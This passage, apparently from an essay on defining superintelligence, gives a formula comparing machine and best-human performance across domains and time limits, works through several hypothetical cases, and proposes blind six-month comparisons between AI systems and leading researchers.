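To make "in time" precise, one can add a time limit T to the earlier formula, which compares the machine's performance a in each domain d with the best person's performance h plus a margin m. Leaving aside tasks where nobody can do much better than people already do, the machine is superintelligent if

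a(d, T) ≥ h(d, T) + m(d, T)

for virtually every domain and for time limits from, say, a minute to ten years. Short limits mostly test what the system already knows, and long ones also test learning, planning and judgement.

The frozen expert passes if its notes are good enough for ten-year projects. The fast learner with no knowledge fails at the short time limits until someone has taught it. The emulated mind does nearly 17 hours of thinking every minute, but that isn't enough to learn medicine, so it would also have to study first. A million copies would probably beat any individual once they had learned different professions. A regulator who wanted the stricter DeepMind standard could replace "the best people" with "large groups of experts" and keep the rest of the wording.

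The most informative tests for current models have long time limits and no answer key. An examiner could give an AI system and several leading researchers six months to work on the same vaguely described problem, then ask other specialists to compare the results without knowing who produced them.
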